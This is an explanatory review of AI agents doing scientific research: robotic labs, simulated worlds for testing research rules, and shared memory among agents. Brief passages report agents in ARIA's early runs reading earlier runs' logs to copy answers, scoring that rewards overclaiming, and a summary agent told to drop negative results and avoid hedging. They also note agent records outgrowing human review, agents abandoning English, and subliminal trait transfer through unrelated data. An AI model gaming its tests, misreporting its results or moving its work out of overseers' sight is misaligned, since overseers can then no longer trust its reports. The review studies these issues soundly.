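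People can make the same mistake without a robot. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 predicted compounds themselves. By their count, only three were previously unreported compounds that formed an ordered structure predicted to be stable. Ten formed disordered versions. A more thorough literature search showed that chemists had already made three of the other products. One of these was in the catalogue of measured structures, but the Materials Project still labelled it theoretical. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found the same confusion in a demonstration of MatterGen, Microsoft's AI system for proposing materials.

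### Agents that could reject each other's work

In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026) gave a group of language-model agents more of the scientific work, including the choice of question. The agents worked with a diamond containing many defects in which a nitrogen atom sits beside a missing carbon atom. Each defect has a spin, which makes it behave like a tiny magnet. Microwave pulses change the spin, and the defect's glow under a laser reveals the spin's state. The spins respond slightly differently to the same pulse, and the detector records only their average.

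Proposer agents suggested research questions without seeing one another's ideas. A principal investigator, or PI, judged the proposals and developed the theory, a computational researcher checked the mathematics, and an experimentalist ran the instrument. A manager passed documents between them, and a safety agent had to approve each experiment. At each decision point, the agent in charge gave a verdict with written reasons and could stop the work or send it back.

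Over about 30 hours the PI rejected 75 proposals, including every one in the first 17 batches. Some repeated known results, some contained logical errors, and others were trivial or impossible to test. The proposers also kept returning to a few ideas, which accounted for 52 of the first 56 fresh proposals. The manager put those ideas on an exclusion list, and the next nine proposals covered seven new directions. The question the PI finally accepted came from a revision of a rejected proposal. The PI's instructions had some influence on this choice, since they told it to choose and strengthen the best proposal and to select none only if no candidate was novel, feasible or impactful.

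### Why L² + 1 settings are enough

The agents asked how many calibration measurements they would need to predict the average signal after any sequence of up to L pulses. The pulses all have the same length and strength, but the experimenter can choose the phase of each, which is the point in the microwave's cycle where the pulse begins. Each spin has its own pulse error, which stays the same throughout the sequence, and nobody knows how these errors vary across the diamond. The PI proved that L² + 1 is the smallest number that is always enough.

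The count is easy to follow for short sequences. With no pulses, there is one signal to measure. A single pulse adds one more, because its phase makes no difference. With two pulses, the signal depends on the difference between their phases and follows a cosine wave of known period. The wave is described by its average height, its size and the position of its peak, so three measurements determine the signal for every other pair of phases. Averaging over spins with different errors changes these three numbers but still gives a cosine wave, so the experimenter needn't know the errors. That makes 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 settings, or 2² + 1. Allowing a third pulse adds five more, making ten.

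The response to any longer sequence is a weighted sum of the responses to the calibration sequences, so applying the same weights to the measured averages gives the prediction. With fewer settings, two different sets of spins could produce identical calibration signals but different signals for an unmeasured sequence.

The original proposal had shown only that 8L² + 6L + 1 settings were enough, or 91 for three pulses. The computational researcher independently confirmed the PI's lower count, which is 26 settings for sequences of up to five pulses and 37 for up to six. It also tested the assumption that a spin's error never changes. For six pulses, the prediction error did not exceed the noise in the light signal when hidden rotations between pulses were at most about 1.2 degrees.

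### A drifting signal

The proof could not show that real spins behave as the model assumes, so the agents designed an experiment. The PI rejected the first design because ordinary interpolation between the calibration points would have predicted the same results, so success would not have favoured the new law. The manager suggested a redesign, and the new version used ten calibration settings to predict four other signals. The law predicted that one combination of the four would differ from zero, while two interpolation methods predicted exactly zero.

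Before any data came in, the PI set the accuracy limits, the controls and the conditions for calling the outcome supporting, contradicting or inconclusive. A failed control would make a run inconclusive, however well the predictions fitted the data.

The first main run met all ten accuracy criteria but failed two controls, which repeated reference measurements with the phase of every pulse shifted by the same amount. Such a shift should change nothing, since only differences in phase matter. The experimentalist found that the signal had risen by 7.6% over the morning, then jumped another 2.9% at 11:48, when someone switched on the room lights. Two control programs, each with its own set of phase shifts, had alternated every ten minutes, so they had sampled the drifting signal at different times. The manager and PI agents had contributed to this problem by replacing the randomised 66-second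 cycles in the original plan with these longer blocks.

The PI kept the verdict as inconclusive. The experimentalist then tried a shorter alternation, which still failed the controls, and a version that switched phases within a single program, which passed. The final run lasted six hours, with the sequences in randomised order and the acceptance criteria unchanged, and it passed every control. The combined signal was 0.0400 ± 0.0004 in the experiment's units, against a prediction of 0.0397 ± 0.0013. The agents had fixed that prediction after collecting the data but before calculating the four target signals.

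People and agents each set some of the rules behind this result:

| Rule | Who set it |
|---|---|
| Voltage and power limits, with safety approval before each experiment | Human researchers |
| Separate roles and conversations, and written verdicts | Human researchers |
| What kind of question to look for | Human researchers |
| Which overused ideas to exclude | The manager agent |
| Accuracy limits, controls and the three possible outcomes | The PI agent |
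| How to measure after the first run failed | The agents together |

The prompts are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how much of the PI's strictness came from its instructions. Mansouri and colleagues compare its safeguards with the preregistration of studies and with "organized scepticism", the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the scientific norm of testing every claim. The case is good evidence that agents can apply such norms to a result that looks successful, but it includes no norm that people hadn't already thought of.

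It is also a single investigation, with no comparison run in which the agents couldn't reject work. The checks had gaps too. The PI judged the measurements from the experimentalist's reports, while the raw counts stayed on the instrument's computer. The final reviewers received only the manuscript, so they might have missed a mistake in the data.

*Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of labour in experiments on defects in diamond. The AI agent forms hypotheses and evaluates data, while fixed code controls the hardware and enforces the safety limits.

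### A target with a price per gram

Success is much easier to measure when the goal is to make something cheaper. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, a preprint from February 2026, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using the contents of broken-up cells instead of living cells. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure the yield from its brightness. After about 36,000 reactions over six months, the protein's cost per gram fell 40%, from a published record of $698 to $422.

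The measure is clear, but GPT-5's share of the credit is harder to determine. Cell extract and DNA made up over 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe. The robots followed protocols written by Ginkgo's staff and added a fixed amount of each to every reaction, less than the earlier recipe used. So GPT-5 didn't choose to cut these ingredients, but it did find mixtures that gave a high yield with less of them. Staff also improved the extract and the DNA partway through, at about the time they gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the earlier record. Performance then jumped, and it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

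Software checked each design for errors before the robots ran it, and only two of GPT-5's 480 plates had serious flaws. In one, a unit-conversion error left only two sugars in the wells. In the early rounds, a second language model in the role of principal investigator scored the designs, but the best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs. An agent's criticism may therefore be a poor substitute for a measurement, at least for this kind of problem. One of the best mixtures also did less well on other proteins. The group tried twelve, and only six reached a yield visible in a standard laboratory test.

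### The cost of checking physical results

Fang, Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrast biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where a computer can often check a candidate solution immediately and at almost no cost. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and it answers only part of the question. The same is true, to different degrees, of the work on powders and diamonds. Room conditions such as lighting can also affect a physical measurement, but they don't change a proof checker's answer. The diamond agents had to repeat a long experiment because the signal had changed, and they detected the change only because they had spent part of their measuring time on controls.

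More robots can produce data faster, but they don't make ambiguous data easier to interpret. The dispute over the meaning of the A-Lab's eight-minute scans lasted more than two years. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends confirming such results with a second, independent kind of measurement. That would help where X-rays cannot distinguish two elements, but it would require more time and equipment and produce another set of data to interpret.

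People also still do much of the physical work. Szymanski and colleagues report that about 3.9% of operations at the A-Lab's stations had errors over a year and a half, and that staff refilled powders and cleaned sample holders by hand. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026) describes graduate students who receive an alert at night when a rack jams or a sample spills and try to fix the problem from bed using the laboratory's cameras. The A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to the same article. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) reports that, in a separate project, eight of 24 samples stuck so firmly to their crucibles that the researchers could not analyse them.

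People also help interpret the results in the A-Lab's more recent work. For *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), the lab prepared 1,035 samples. The robots failed to recover 26 as powder, and the researchers excluded nine more because the X-ray analysis was poor. A newer program, Dara, ranked several possible explanations of each X-ray pattern by how well they fitted, and human experts then reviewed its conclusions.

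## Agents in simulated worlds: can machines find better rules for choosing experiments?

Two research methods are very hard to compare in a real laboratory. The agents that studied diamond spins needed six hours to settle one prediction, and nobody could check the result against a known answer. In a computer simulation, an experiment may take a fraction of a second, and the programmer already knows the laws of the simulated world. Researchers can therefore run both methods thousands of times and measure how much each discovers.

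Krenn and Champion propose automating part of the philosophy of science with such simulations. Philosophers have long argued about the rules of research. Karl Popper, for instance, held that scientists should try to refute their theories. Krenn and Champion would write rules like this as policies, procedures that take the evidence so far and return the next step, such as a new hypothesis or experimental design. "Repeat any surprising result twice" is a simple policy. A computer would run many policies in simulated worlds, score each by the quality of its discoveries, and keep the best. It could also keep a varied set, in the spirit of Paul Feyerabend, who thought science should not have a single method.

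They also see a danger in this, known as Goodhart's law. A measure stops being a good one once people or programs aim for it. Suppose the score is the number of true laws in a policy's final report. A policy that lists every possible law will score very well without discovering anything. If the score subtracts points for wrong laws, the selection may favour policies that report only the obvious ones. Krenn and Champion leave the choice of score open.

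The simulated worlds can also be flawed tests. Language models are trained on physics textbooks, so a world with familiar laws may test only their memory. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) pairs each familiar world with a "twin" in which the law is different. An audit of its simulator found a conserved quantity, similar to energy, that the designers had not intended. An agent that correctly reported this quantity would have been marked wrong under the intended answers. A formula can also predict well without matching the true law, so *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) grades the structure of the submitted law instead of its fit to the data.

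### Random experiments against planned ones

The study closest to what Krenn and Champion have in mind uses no language models. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman simulated a community of scientists to compare several rules for choosing experiments. Each scientist was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its observations and then tries to reconstruct them. The world was a landscape with several hills (a mixture of Gaussian distributions), and each experiment measured one spot. Some scientists chose experiments that might falsify their theories, some looked for novelty, and some chose at random.

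The agents that chose experiments at random learned the most about the landscape. The others kept returning to a narrow part of it, and because their theories fitted the data they had collected, they had no way to notice the problem. Marina Dubova and colleagues conclude that choosing experiments by theory may damage science without scientists realising it. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method*, Dubova says the result goes against what students are taught, which is to use experiments to confirm what is known, challenge a dominant theory or settle a dispute between two theories.

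A small example shows how this can happen. A drug comes in doses from 0 to 10. Its effect equals the dose up to 5 and then falls by one for each further unit, so dose 10 has no effect. Three researchers have all tested doses 0, 1 and 2 and believe the effect always equals the dose. Each can run two more tests. After those tests, each researcher joins their results with straight lines, extends the last line to dose 10, and uses the lines to predict the effect of every dose.

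| How the researcher chooses | Doses tested | Average error over all 11 doses |
|---|---|---|
| Next to results that already fit the theory | 3 and 4 | 2.7 |
| At random | Any two of the remaining eight | 0.8, averaged over the 28 possible pairs |
| Where the theory makes its most extreme prediction, then halfway back | 10 and 6 | 0.3 |

All three theories fit their own data perfectly, so the first researcher has no reason to doubt the theory. The random researcher has a 25 in 28 chance of testing at least one dose above 5 and discovering that the theory is false. But the third researcher, who also uses the theory to choose doses, does better than the random researcher does on average. The result depends on how a researcher turns "test your theory" into a procedure.

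Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, repeated the comparison with more realistic worlds. Dubova was a co-author, so this is not an independent check. Instead of hills, they used four published models of human behaviour, covering how people sort objects, choose between gambles, name the colour of a printed word and switch between tasks. The simulated scientist fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model common in psychology. It began with ten evenly spaced experiments and then ran 50 rounds of ten, choosing them by one of five rules. The group ran each combination of rule and world 20 times, for a total of 400 simulations.

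| Rule for choosing the next experiment | Compared with random choice in the four worlds |
|---|---|
| Furthest from anything tried so far | No clear difference in any |
| Where the current model is least certain | Worse in one, no clear difference in three |
| Where two rival models disagree most | Worse in all four |
| Where the current model will probably be most wrong | Better in one, worse in three |

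Some of the losses to random choice were large. In the task-switching world, the falsification rule (last in the table) ended with an error 23% higher than that of random choice, and its error grew as more data came in. In the world of gambles, its error was lower than that of random choice, but only by about 2%. Musslick and colleagues explain the failures by the narrow range of conditions that the guided rules sampled. This can't be the whole explanation, because the falsification rule also collected far less varied data than random choice did in the world of gambles, where it performed better.

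The main objection to random choice is that it breaks down when there are too many possible experiments. With one drug at 11 doses there are 11 experiments, but with six drugs at 11 doses each there are nearly 1.8 million combinations. The positions of the 18 atoms in a cyclohexane molecule take 54 coordinates to describe, and a chemist who placed the atoms at random would almost never find a stable arrangement. The hilly landscape was easier to search. Random choice may still work in a large space if only a few underlying factors matter, as Musslick and colleagues point out, but a researcher doesn't usually know this beforehand. Dubova and colleagues also concede that every rule they tried, including the random one, requires somebody to decide first which experiments are possible. That decision is a good part of the theoretical work.

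Ross King's group had found the opposite with the yeast system that preceded Adam, where random choice was by far the most expensive strategy. The two findings are probably compatible. King's system had a list of hypotheses that was certain to include the right one, so every well-chosen experiment brought it closer to the answer. In the other simulations, the scientist's model could be wrong in ways it could not represent, and a wrong model is a poor guide for choosing experiments. If so, a good policy would follow its theory when the evidence supports it, but also run some random experiments in case the theory is wrong. Neither study tested such a mixture.

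### Albert's hidden laws and forty-part alloy

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, tested language models in its own simulated worlds. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) describe a research agent called Albert, which divides the work among several roles. An Explorer makes the first observations. A Theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments, a Director picks an experiment, and a Technician carries it out. When the record gets too long for the model to read, a Chronicler condenses it.

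Albert worked in five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each had three to six instruments and about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth. Albert had up to 24 hours to find them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules in chemistry and all but one in the causal world. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two in chemistry. Neither found more than three of the five in ecology, physics or genetics, where there were some rules that no model found. These results are each model's best of three attempts in each world, so they are little guide to how reliably it finds the rules.

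Other models marked the answers, and people checked many of them. The marking gave no credit for partly correct rules and no penalty for false ones. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge that a model with three true rules and two invented ones may tie with a model that reported only the same three true rules. Using this score to select policies would reward overclaiming, as one would expect from Goodhart's law.

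In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts and tried to read the results there instead of doing the experiments, so ARIA isolated the runs from one another. Rowstron and Chadha don't call this cheating, since old logs are relevant evidence and a good human scientist wouldn't ignore earlier work. But it ruined the comparison, because we can't learn how to find answers from a policy that copies them. Anyone comparing policies this way has to assume that the agents will find any such shortcut.

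A second task was closer to engineering. Albert had to mix 40 compounds into the best possible alloy, using noisy measurements of properties such as hardness and conductivity. Each experiment after the first 15 lowered the score. Random search would not work, because even if the good mixtures took up half the range of every ingredient, a random mixture would be among them only about once in a trillion tries.

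ARIA ran four models, 50 times each, in four configurations:

- Albert used the instruments directly, with no other help.
- Albert could also write and run its own programs.
- Albert could also pass general advice on strategy to later runs, though a filter removed exact answers.
- Albert had both the programs and the advice.

The extra equipment did not help much by itself. When the models could write programs, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments per run, against about 35 for GPT-5.4. Gemini often wrote ambitious optimisers that ran out of time or memory, while GPT-5.4 tended to write small scripts that varied the best mixture so far. When GPT-5.4 also had advice, it used only about 22.5 experiments per run.

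The advice is the part of this work most relevant to machine-made rules. An agent that tells its successors to repeat a measurement that looks lucky before trusting it has written down a piece of scientific method. However, any laboratory supervisor would recognise this rule, and advice did not reliably raise the scores. Advice could also become outdated or make later runs search too narrowly.

### What "2.3 times as efficient" measures

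Albert's worlds had no human participants, but in *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared 20 models with human experts on eight tasks from AI research. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their benchmark supplies the problems, so it measures only experiment design and interpretation.

The group keeps its tasks secret but published one that it didn't use. The researcher gets about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages and must select 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score measures how well the trained model predicts good text. Every language counts equally, though there is over a hundred times as much Mandarin as Zulu. A sensible first experiment is to give each language an equal share, without filtering, as a baseline for later selections.

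The person or model being tested only describes experiments and reads reports. The same second AI agent writes and runs the code for everyone, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one high-end chip. The group recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came out 2.3 times as efficient as that standard. To compare two attempts, Jaffe and Sherburn take the weaker one's final score and find when the stronger one first reached it. If the expert's best score took the full 40 hours and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. At 2.3, the model would need a little over 17 hours. The multiplier measures only computing time on the experiments, so it doesn't mean the model's results were 2.3 times as good. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because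 the multiplier varies enormously from task to task.

Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. So the recent gains are mostly in reaching a good result sooner, which is very useful when experiments are expensive. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. But reaching good results sooner does not yet amount to finding things that people would have missed.

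The group also looked for new ideas by having a language model classify 540 final submissions by whether they tuned a known recipe, combined known parts, changed a part or invented one. None contained an invented part, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts didn't invent anything either, which weakens this as evidence against the models. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed a part. Perhaps 40 hours on one chip isn't enough for invention, or these tasks don't call for it.

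In the best human attempts, people first repeated an experiment to measure how much its result varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. Ignoring improvements that fall within normal variation is a basic rule for accepting results, and the models can evidently choose experiments efficiently without following it. They also rely on a clear score. When the group hid the scoring from two models on four tasks, the models' multipliers fell by half or slightly more, although with so few tasks this could be chance.

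Another version of the test made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of sitting idle. The model then often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results and listed conditions for abandoning an experiment, both familiar habits among human scientists. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the data are also compatible with no gain.

### Selecting the rules themselves

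TasteVal ranks researchers without changing their rules. *FreeEvolve* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does revise the rules. It resembles a small-scale version of Krenn and Champion's proposal, but it studies AI agents instead of nature. An inner agent tries to improve a target agent by editing the target's instructions and testing the changes. It follows a text file of advice on how to run such a campaign. An outer agent edits this advice and scores each new version by having the inner agent follow it through a whole campaign, then measuring how good the resulting target agents are.

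People wrote the original advice, which was to treat test results as the source of truth, keep all the evidence and build on the best-supported version. It didn't specify which tests to run, how often to repeat them or when to stop. With this advice, the inner agent improved a new target agent by at most 1.1 percentage points on tasks it hadn't seen. With the evolved advice, the gain was between 2.2 and 13.8 points, depending on the benchmark.

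A version of the evolved advice learned on a benchmark for conversational agents also raised the score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, from 55.4% to 64.3%. It did at least as well as advice learned on the puzzles themselves. Advice that only gamed the first benchmark would be unlikely to help on the second, so this is some evidence that selection can produce generally useful rules. However, Kong and colleagues ran each search only once, and a repeat might turn out differently.

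Here a machine changed the rules of inquiry: what to test, how much evidence to collect and when to stop. People still set the goal, the scoring and the resource limits, and the agent could not change them. Other systems, such as *EvoSim* (2026), revise a stored set of their own procedures as they work.

Whether this amounts to a new scientific method depends on how much of a method you think consists of choosing experiments. Better choices can save a lot of time and money, and machines may eventually find a policy that no person would have thought of. So far the useful rules have human precedents. Even random choice, the most surprising winner, resembles how drug companies have long screened large collections of compounds with little guidance from theory, and in that case it was people who made the comparison and drew the lesson. The rules for accepting a claim have changed least, because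 people had defined success in advance in each of these simulations. Agents that work on open problems have no such definition and would need to agree on standards among themselves, which is a matter of norms as much as search.

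## Shared memory among research agents: from AgentRxiv to Station

Agents can agree on standards only if they can read one another's work. A research agent working alone can draw on its training and the human literature, but not on what other agents have recently tried. Since 2025, several groups have therefore given their agents a shared memory. AgentRxiv, an early example, held finished papers. Later systems also store failed experiments, research procedures and arguments.

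### Forty papers about one test

AgentRxiv (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) is a preprint server for "laboratories" made up of language-model agents with roles such as PhD student, postdoc and professor. A laboratory can search for earlier reports on similar subjects and post its own, which others can read immediately.

In the main experiment, one laboratory wrote 40 papers in a row on improving answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The test was MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Before each paper, the agents read five earlier agent papers and five ordinary preprints. Accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.2%.

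The 70.2% is the model's score without any special technique, and asking it to reason step by step gives about 71%. The control for shared memory was instead a set of agents working in isolation, without access to earlier agent papers, and they improved less. This is evidence that the store helps, but the size of the benefit is less certain, because the best of many techniques scored on the same 500 problems will probably look somewhat better than it is. On other tests and with other models, the winning technique raised scores by 3.3% on average.

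Three laboratories sharing the server reached nearly 80%, and got there faster, but used more computing for each gain. Laboratories working at the same time can't learn from results the others haven't posted yet.

### Keeping failures and procedures

In *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), agents share their failures as well as their successes, whereas papers mostly record what worked. The agents read a common account of the experiments so far and form teams around promising hypotheses, with no central planner assigning the work. They criticise proposals before using computing time on them.

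In one test, the agents tried to improve the training of a language model that was already well tuned. They found seven improvements that met the acceptance criteria, while Autoresearch, a single-agent system, found none. In another, they looked for a way to predict how strongly variants of the coronavirus spike protein and ACE2, the human protein it attaches to, bind to each other. The measure was how well the predicted ranking matched the one in laboratory data. The agents' method beat the best existing model by 12.5%. Gao and colleagues then applied it unchanged to all 217 data sets in the ProteinGym collection, where it beat the previous best by 6.5%.

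Neither result shows how much the record of failures contributed, because a single agent also lacks teammates to criticise its plans. That criticism alone might account for much of the difference.

*AUTOSCI* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more structured memory. Its long-term part consists of linked pages about topics, papers, concepts, methods, background knowledge and researchers. A separate part tracks the current project's ideas, experiments, manuscripts and reviews, each with a status. An idea, for example, starts as "proposed" and may end as "validated" or "failed". When a project ends, the system copies the project's reusable findings, failed attempts and unresolved limitations to the long-term pages.

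AutoSci also stores more than 30 "skills", which are procedures for tasks from reading the literature to answering reviewers. After criticism from a user or a disappointing experiment, the system can rewrite a skill and save it as a new version. Its memory therefore includes part of a full scientific method, along with the findings it produced.

Qian and colleagues present two complete projects, one on faster code for graphics chips and one on drug discovery. An automated reviewer gave the resulting papers 6.3 and 5.8 out of 10, but these scores don't show whether the rewritten skills are better than the old ones, because the rest of the system also affected the papers. Testing that would require running the same projects with the old and the new skills, much as FreeEvolve's developers compared their original advice with the evolved version.

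### Station's rooms and archive

Chung and Du (2025), in *The Station*, introduced a simulated research institute with no director. Agents built on different companies' models choose their own questions and decide whom to work with. Time passes in "ticks", and in each tick every agent receives new information and responds once. To do something, an agent has to go to the right room:

| Room | What agents do there |
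|---|---|
| Research Center | Describe experiments to a coding assistant, which runs them, and read the reports |
| Archive Room | Publish papers and read accepted ones |
| Mail Room | Send private messages |
| Public Memory Room | Discuss ideas in lasting threads, without review |
| Common Room | Talk in a live group chat that shows only recent messages |
| Reflection Chamber | Think about one prompt for several turns without interruption |
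| Private Memory Room | Keep notes for themselves and their successors |

A reviewer agent judges each paper before it enters the archive. The reviewer's instructions follow the guidelines for workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors must combine their experiments into a coherent account instead of listing them.

Agents retire after at most 150 ticks. A successor can take over a retired agent's name and private notes, so Noesis III can read what Noesis I and II left. Newcomers spend their first 20 ticks without access to the common knowledge, which gives them time to form ideas before they see everyone else's.

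One task in the 2025 experiments was to merge measurements of single cells from different studies, removing technical differences while keeping biological ones. An agent called Praxis II was stuck until it found a remark in its predecessor's notes that treating all data points the same can hurt performance. It then proposed mixing cells from different studies more freely where the data are dense and more cautiously where they are sparse. More than 1,000 ticks later, other agents were still using its code, in the method that set a record. The improvement was small, 0.5877 against 0.5867, but the idea can be traced from one agent's notes to another agent's program.

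### Can the agents manage without a score?

The 2025 tasks all had a score to guide the agents. Du and Chung (2026) removed the score in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They worried about the "streetlight effect", in which researchers look where it is easy to look, and added two mechanisms against it. A Supervisor agent makes each of the other agents keep to its chosen direction for at least 60 ticks. Every 50 ticks, a procedure called Meta Reflection makes each agent review its own work from the viewpoint of an outside human expert.

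Du and Chung gave the agents the main questions from three recent papers at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, along with the models or simulations needed to study them. They withheld the papers' findings and cut off internet access. Before the runs, they divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 points. Station's final reports contained 62.7% of these points, supported with evidence. Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one OpenAI agent directs others, recovered 15.4%. AI Scientist-v2, another centrally controlled system, recovered 14.4% to 20.6%, depending on its language model.

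Station did best on a paper about a neural network that solves Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agents almost always found signs of planning inside the network, but they missed the deeper finding that it plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Some of the papers may have been in the models' training data, although the other systems used similar models and recovered far less. Chung is also a co-author of the Sokoban paper, so the test was not entirely independent, but Du and Chung have published the lists of findings and all the reports.

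Du and Chung don't report a run of Station without the archive, so it is unclear how much the archive contributed to Station's lead. Their only ablation, a rerun with parts of the system removed, took away the Supervisor and Meta Reflection together. Recovery on the Sokoban task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. That is still three times the best rival score, so Station's other features, including the archive, the mixture of models and the freedom to choose questions, probably matter a great deal. Nobody has separated their effects.

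Two details of the experiment suggest caution in crediting the archive. The Codex agents also had instructions to keep a shared register of approaches, including the ones they had ruled out, but still did poorly. Station recovered 61.2% of the findings in the first 100 ticks and only another 1.5 percentage points in the next 200, even as its archive grew. The agents may have made other discoveries in that time, but those would not count toward a fixed list of findings.

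Du and Chung also set two questions without a target paper. One was about subliminal learning, in which a language model passes on a trait through unrelated data. For example, a model that prefers cats writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers starts to prefer cats too. The training adjusts small add-ons called adapters, and the agents found that the trait stops spreading when the adapters are too large. Human researchers independently reported the same pattern. The pattern disappeared in later work that tuned the learning rate for each adapter size and used enough data, so the researchers and the agents had both overgeneralized.

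The agents also found a remedy that Du and Chung believe is new, which is to train large adapters only in the network's early layers. In follow-up tests, this raised the second model's preference for cats from 4.4% to 30.2% and also worked for four other animals.

The second question was how to stop models that interpret images from describing things that aren't there. The agents halved the output of one component in each of the last two layers, and correct answers rose from 28 to 35 out of 40. On 1,000 new examples, the same model improved by only 0.8 percentage points, though a different model improved by 12.7.

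Du and Chung answer the question in their title with a qualified yes. In a suitable environment, agents can make meaningful progress on open-ended problems, but they are still much worse than human researchers at judging what is worth doing. An author of the Sokoban paper rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond its findings, and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5 because they dwelt on minor details.

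This is a human standard, and Station teaches it to its agents. One Meta Reflection prompt says that human researchers are often better at open problems and asks how the agent could work more like them. That may well be good advice, but if agents had a worthwhile standard of their own, teaching them the human one would tend to suppress it, and counting rediscovered human findings would not reveal it.

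### Papers for people and packages for machines

Station's agents write papers because people do. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) argues that papers are a poor format for agents because they turn a branching search into a tidy story that leaves out failed attempts. In 24,008 agent runs on research engineering tasks, failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the cost, and an agent that can't read about those failures may repeat them. Papers also omit practical details. A set of 23 machine-learning papers fully specified only 45.4% of the 8,921 requirements for reproducing them.

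Their alternative, the agent-native research artifact, is a folder with four parts. One sets out the claims and reasoning, and another holds the code with every setting. A third records the whole search as a tree, with a note at each dead end on what failed and what the agents learned. The last contains the raw results, and each claim points to the results that support it. An agent checking the work can receive the code without the results, so it can't copy the expected numbers.

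Agents given such a package correctly answered 93.7% of questions about a piece of research, compared with 72.4% when given the paper and its code. Their success rate at reproducing the research rose less, from 57.4% to 64.4%, so missing information seems to be only part of what makes reproduction hard.

Pratt (2026), in *Symposium*, focuses more on trust. In this system nobody can alter a published item, so a correction is a new publication that names the one it replaces. An argument must include its claim, the claim's scope, its purpose and the reasons for its verdict. The purpose matters because evidence that justifies a cheap follow-up experiment may not justify a treatment. Authors must also declare which of their content counts as evidence, and others can cite only that content as evidence, down to a single cell in a table.

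Adam's logical records used a fixed vocabulary so that ordinary software could process them. Pratt instead leaves most fields as free text, since language models can read informal writing. The required fields work as prompts, because an agent that has to fill in "scope" must either consider the scope or choose to ignore it. Pratt illustrates the system with synthetic examples, so we don't yet know whether real communities reason better with it.

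*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) discusses a related format, the evidence graph, which represents the research process as a network. In its simplest form, the network links each claim to the evidence for it. Each format gives a human reader something different:

| Record | What a human reader gains | What a human reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paper | A short account in a sensible order, with the author's view of what matters | Most failures, many settings, and the exact path from claim to data |
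| Agent-native artifact | Dead ends, complete settings, code and raw results | The story, and the hedges and connecting words, which the format removes |
| Symposium argument | Assumptions, purpose, precise citations and earlier versions | A single current view, since the reader has to find corrections and weigh rival arguments |
| Claim-to-evidence graph | A quick way to see what a claim depends on | The reasons why the evidence supports the claim, unless someone adds them |

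Liu and colleagues would keep papers as summaries generated from the full package. Station already works roughly this way, because a final agent turns the archive into a report of at least 8,000 words for outsiders. Under its instructions, the agent may leave out negative results that aren't important to the main story and should present the strongest findings "confidently without unnecessary hedging". A machine-written summary can therefore omit much the same information as a human paper. Being able to consult the full record is still an advantage, but only if the record is readable and somebody has time to read it.

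*Agentic Economies* warns that human experts may be unable to follow long agent logs, and that relying mainly on records made for agents could hinder oversight. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of agents to work on optimisation and physical science, and within weeks had more results than they could review. They estimate that a full review would take months. The shared memory stores described here are still mostly ordinary text, but that could change, since some agents on Moltbook have already stopped using English.

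### How mistakes spread through a common store

A shared store passes on mistakes as efficiently as findings. Suppose that one report in 20 contains a serious mistake that nobody notices, and that each report relies on five earlier ones, which each rely on five more. The newest report then depends on 31 reports, including itself (1 + 5 + 25). If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 31 are free of serious mistakes is 0.95³¹, or about 20%. A check that catches nine mistakes out of ten raises the chance to about 86%. In practice, many mistakes do no harm to later work, and a new experiment may expose an old error, but checking reports before they enter the store is clearly very useful.

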